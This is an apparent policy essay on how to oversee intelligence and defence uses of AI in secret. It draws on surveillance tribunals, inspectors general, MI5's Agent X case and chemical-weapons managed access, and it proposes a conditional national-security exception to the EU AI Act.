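A specialist tribunal can investigate a complaint without telling the public, or even the complainant, everything it finds, as Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal does with complaints about surveillance. It can also reject government requests for secrecy that go too far. When Apple challenged the home secretary's powers to make companies keep their systems open to lawful access, the government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal ruled that the public could know the bare facts.

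A secret court in the United States approves foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress requires the government to review the court's most significant opinions for release, and Patel credits the redacted versions with showing the public how certain programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. She proposes the same treatment for the court's opinions on AI.

That court normally hears only from the government, so it can miss errors in an application. An inspector general, who investigates a department from within and has access to its classified files, can find those errors later. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. The inspector general published most of the findings, with redactions.

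Inspectors general are easier to remove than judges. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. The same month, he removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. Deeks would model her expert board on this one. An AI watchdog is unlikely to constrain a president much if that president can dismiss it at will.

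### When an agency misleads its overseers

All these procedures depend on agencies telling the truth, and in one British case MI5 did not. MI5 has a policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. An officer departed from it when speaking to a BBC journalist about a man known as Agent X. MI5 then assured the High Court, the special advocates, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and IPCO that it had kept to the policy.

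An independent investigation, summarised in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), found "serious and systemic failures". The officer had known the truth throughout. MI5's file contained evidence that should have prompted further questions, but MI5 repeated to IPCO what it had told the court. The BBC's own record of the conversations showed that the account was false.

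IPCO's inspectors had already found significant failings in how MI5 handled Agent X, and required changes. But IPCO accepted an assurance about what the officer had told the journalist. An overseer of AI should therefore collect logs and test results directly, where possible, instead of asking an agency to describe them.

### Inspecting a site without seeing everything

Arms inspectors have to check other countries' secret sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, under rules known as managed access.

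Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country hosting a challenge inspection can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let only one inspector into a sensitive room. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty, and it can ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. But according to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion in some other way, and it cannot use national security to hide a breach.

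Much of the approach used in chemical weapons inspections could work for AI. An evaluator could run an agreed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons and receive only a pass or fail, much as a chemist would learn only whether a listed substance was present. An agency could redact sources' names in a log and let the evaluator choose which entries to read. Software is harder to inspect than a factory, though, because an agency could show one version of a model and use another. The evaluator would need to verify that the tested version is the one in use.

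The bigger weakness is that governments have not put the method into practice. The Convention's members have had thousands of routine inspections, but *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called a challenge inspection "uncharted territory", and no government appears to have requested one since. *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (Deeks, 2023) also predicts that global agreement on security AI will be very difficult without a crisis. Managed access is therefore more promising as a technique for a country's own inspectors than as a model for an AI treaty.

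### What two American exclusions cost

A 1998 U.S. statute lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility under the chemical weapons treaty if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The treaty itself lets a host country protect secrets during an inspection but gives it no right to refuse one on those grounds.

No president appears to have used the power to refuse an inspection, so any harm would come from its effect on other governments. A country that the United States wanted to inspect could cite the American statute and claim the same right. Governments also avoid challenge inspections for diplomatic reasons, so the statute alone doesn't explain the lack of them. Managed access already let the United States hide anything unrelated to chemical weapons, so the exclusion mainly added a way to leave a suspicion unanswered.

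The other exclusion is in the US Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. An Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access than an ordinary safeguards agreement. The US protocol, in force since 2009, excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" and to related places and information, and the US government decides what qualifies.

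This exclusion did little to weaken the IAEA's verification work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspectors are not trying to show that it has no bomb, and the United States accepted the Protocol voluntarily. The exclusion mainly made the system less fair, because the United States asks other countries to accept more than it does. In a country that has promised never to build nuclear weapons, the same exclusion would keep inspectors out of the sites they most need to see. The standard Protocol gives such countries managed access instead.

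Excluding an activity from a law does little harm if the law can achieve its aim without covering that activity. The EU AI Act's aims include protecting fundamental rights, which an intelligence service can threaten at least as easily as a shop can. By that measure, excluding intelligence services does significant harm to the Act's aims.

### What cleared evaluators can check

Evaluators with security clearances can do most technical safety checks, because the results are useful even if few people see them. Since 2024, specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration have tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. This shows that secret testing is practical, although in that case a government was testing a company. Testing a defence ministry's model would require evaluators who do not answer to the ministry.

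| Question | Who can check it | What the public needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with weapons or cyberattacks? | Cleared evaluators | Confirmation that the test took place |
| How often is it wrong, and about whom? | Cleared evaluators with realistic data | Broad results where safe |
| Could someone steal or alter it? | Cleared security specialists | Confirmation of an independent review |
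| Do staff check its output before acting? | Inspectors who read the logs | Number of serious failures |
| What may the agency use AI for? | Legislators, courts and voters | The full rule |
| Has the system harmed anyone? | Investigators, with evidence from outside | The findings, as soon as safe |

The items in the last two rows need the most publicity. Secret rules raise the same problems as the unpublished American framework for frontier models. Victims and journalists may also have evidence that is missing from an agency's files, as the BBC did about Agent X.

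### A conditional alternative to the EU exclusion

The AI Act could have treated security uses as an exception with conditions, instead of excluding them from its scope. A clause of that kind might look like this:

1. **Purpose.** An intelligence service or armed force, or a contractor under its direction, may set aside a duty under this law for a particular AI system. The use must serve only national security or defence, and compliance must be likely to harm that purpose.
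2. **Written reason.** Before first use, the responsible minister signs a statement that describes the system and the threat, lists each duty set aside and explains why the agency cannot meet it even in secret.
3. **Fixed duties.** The agency always tests the system in realistic conditions, protects it from theft, keeps logs that its users cannot alter and reports serious failures to the reviewer. A person examines the underlying material before the agency acts against any individual.
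4. **Reviewer.** An independent reviewer with a clearance and technical staff must approve the statement, and may inspect the system, logs and files at any time. In an emergency the agency may start first, but must stop after three working days without approval.
5. **Time limit.** Approval ends after 12 months, or sooner if the system or its use changes substantially.
6. **Public counts.** The reviewer publishes the number of requests, approvals, refusals, emergency starts and serious failures each year.

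The words "even in secret" matter most, because they stop a ministry from citing secrecy to avoid duties that involve no publication. The clause also prevents an agency from granting its own waivers, which the American framework of 2024 allowed. It covers only duties, so legislators would have to decide separately whether any of the Act's outright bans should have a security exception.

Governments would object that the EU has no power to impose this, since the treaties leave national security to the member states. They might well win that argument, at least over a service's own systems. But a national parliament could still adopt the clause for its own agencies.

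### A message-sorting model under the clause

Suppose an intelligence service wants to use a language model to sort messages it intercepts under an existing warrant. The service is looking for people a foreign state has recruited to sabotage power stations. The model would translate each message and pass suspicious ones to analysts.

The purpose qualifies, because a serious attack on the power supply could destabilise a country. In the written reason, the minister waives the duties to register the system publicly and to tell people that it has analysed their messages. The service also wanted to skip the risk assessment, but the minister's lawyers cannot explain why it couldn't be written in secret, so it is still required.

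The reviewer's engineers then examine the tests. Suppose 100 of a million messages are about sabotage, and the model finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000. Fewer than one in 100 flagged messages is relevant. The reviewer can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing how the model works. It might accept the result if analysts read the originals and quickly delete the mistakes, but not if the service planned to put the sender of every flagged message on a watchlist.

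The engineers also find that the model misses half the relevant messages in one dialect. The service says it cannot reveal why that dialect matters, because the explanation would identify a source. As in managed access, the reviewer lets the service withhold the source's name but asks for another way to settle the point. The service agrees to have a speaker of the dialect check a random sample of messages, and the reviewer approves the system for six months.

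In the fourth month, the supplier delivers a new version of the model. If it differs substantially from the old one, the approval ends and the service has to repeat the tests before using it. Later, a police drugs squad asks to borrow the system. The squad's work is law enforcement, so the clause does not apply and the police have to meet the ordinary duties in full.

At the end of the year, the public sees one more approval in the reviewer's figures. A foreign spy could learn from them that the service uses AI, but would surely have assumed that already.

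### Cost, delay, leaks and captured overseers

Oversight of this kind costs less than one might expect. The British government gave IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26 to oversee some 600 public bodies. Reviewing an AI system would cost more than reviewing a warrant, because it takes engineers and computing power, but there would be far fewer cases. Staffing may be harder than funding, since people who can test advanced models earn high salaries and many would not want to spend months getting a clearance.

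Agencies will also say that they cannot wait. The emergency rule covers sudden threats, but agencies may overuse it. IPCO aims to decide urgent requests for phone and internet records within six working hours. The share of requests that applicants marked urgent more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25 per cent, and inspectors found that some bodies were misusing the label. After IPCO intervened, the share fell to 18 per cent by November. That drop is a good reason for the clause to require a public count of emergency starts.

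Every additional person with access to a secret could leak it, so it is reasonable to keep the review team small and give each member only the files they need. But agencies already share secrets with the contractors who build their systems, and their own handling also puts secrets at risk. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) reports that MI5 and GCHQ could not find a considerable number of portable devices, some of which may have held top secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. Public reporting also seems manageable. The commissioner used to send sensitive details to the prime minister separately, but for 2024 he could cover everything in the published report.

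The most serious objection is that overseers who spend years working in secret with intelligence officers may come to share the officers' views, and hardly anyone can check the overseers' work. Britain adds to this risk by letting the home secretary, who signs many of the warrants, set IPCO's budget. In its 2024 report, IPCO complained that the press had "crudely (and erroneously)" described the powers in the Apple case as a backdoor, while the case was still going on. IPCO may have been right about the law, but defending the government's powers in public makes its independence harder to believe.

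Some of this can be fixed. Parliament could set the reviewer's budget and appoint the reviewer for a single fixed term. A special advocate could argue against the agency when it asks the reviewer to approve its most intrusive systems. Employees and contractors could have a legal right to take concerns straight to the reviewer, and officials who knowingly mislead the reviewer could face prosecution. None of these measures would guarantee that an agency tells the truth, so people outside the system would still need to be able to bring complaints and publish what they find.
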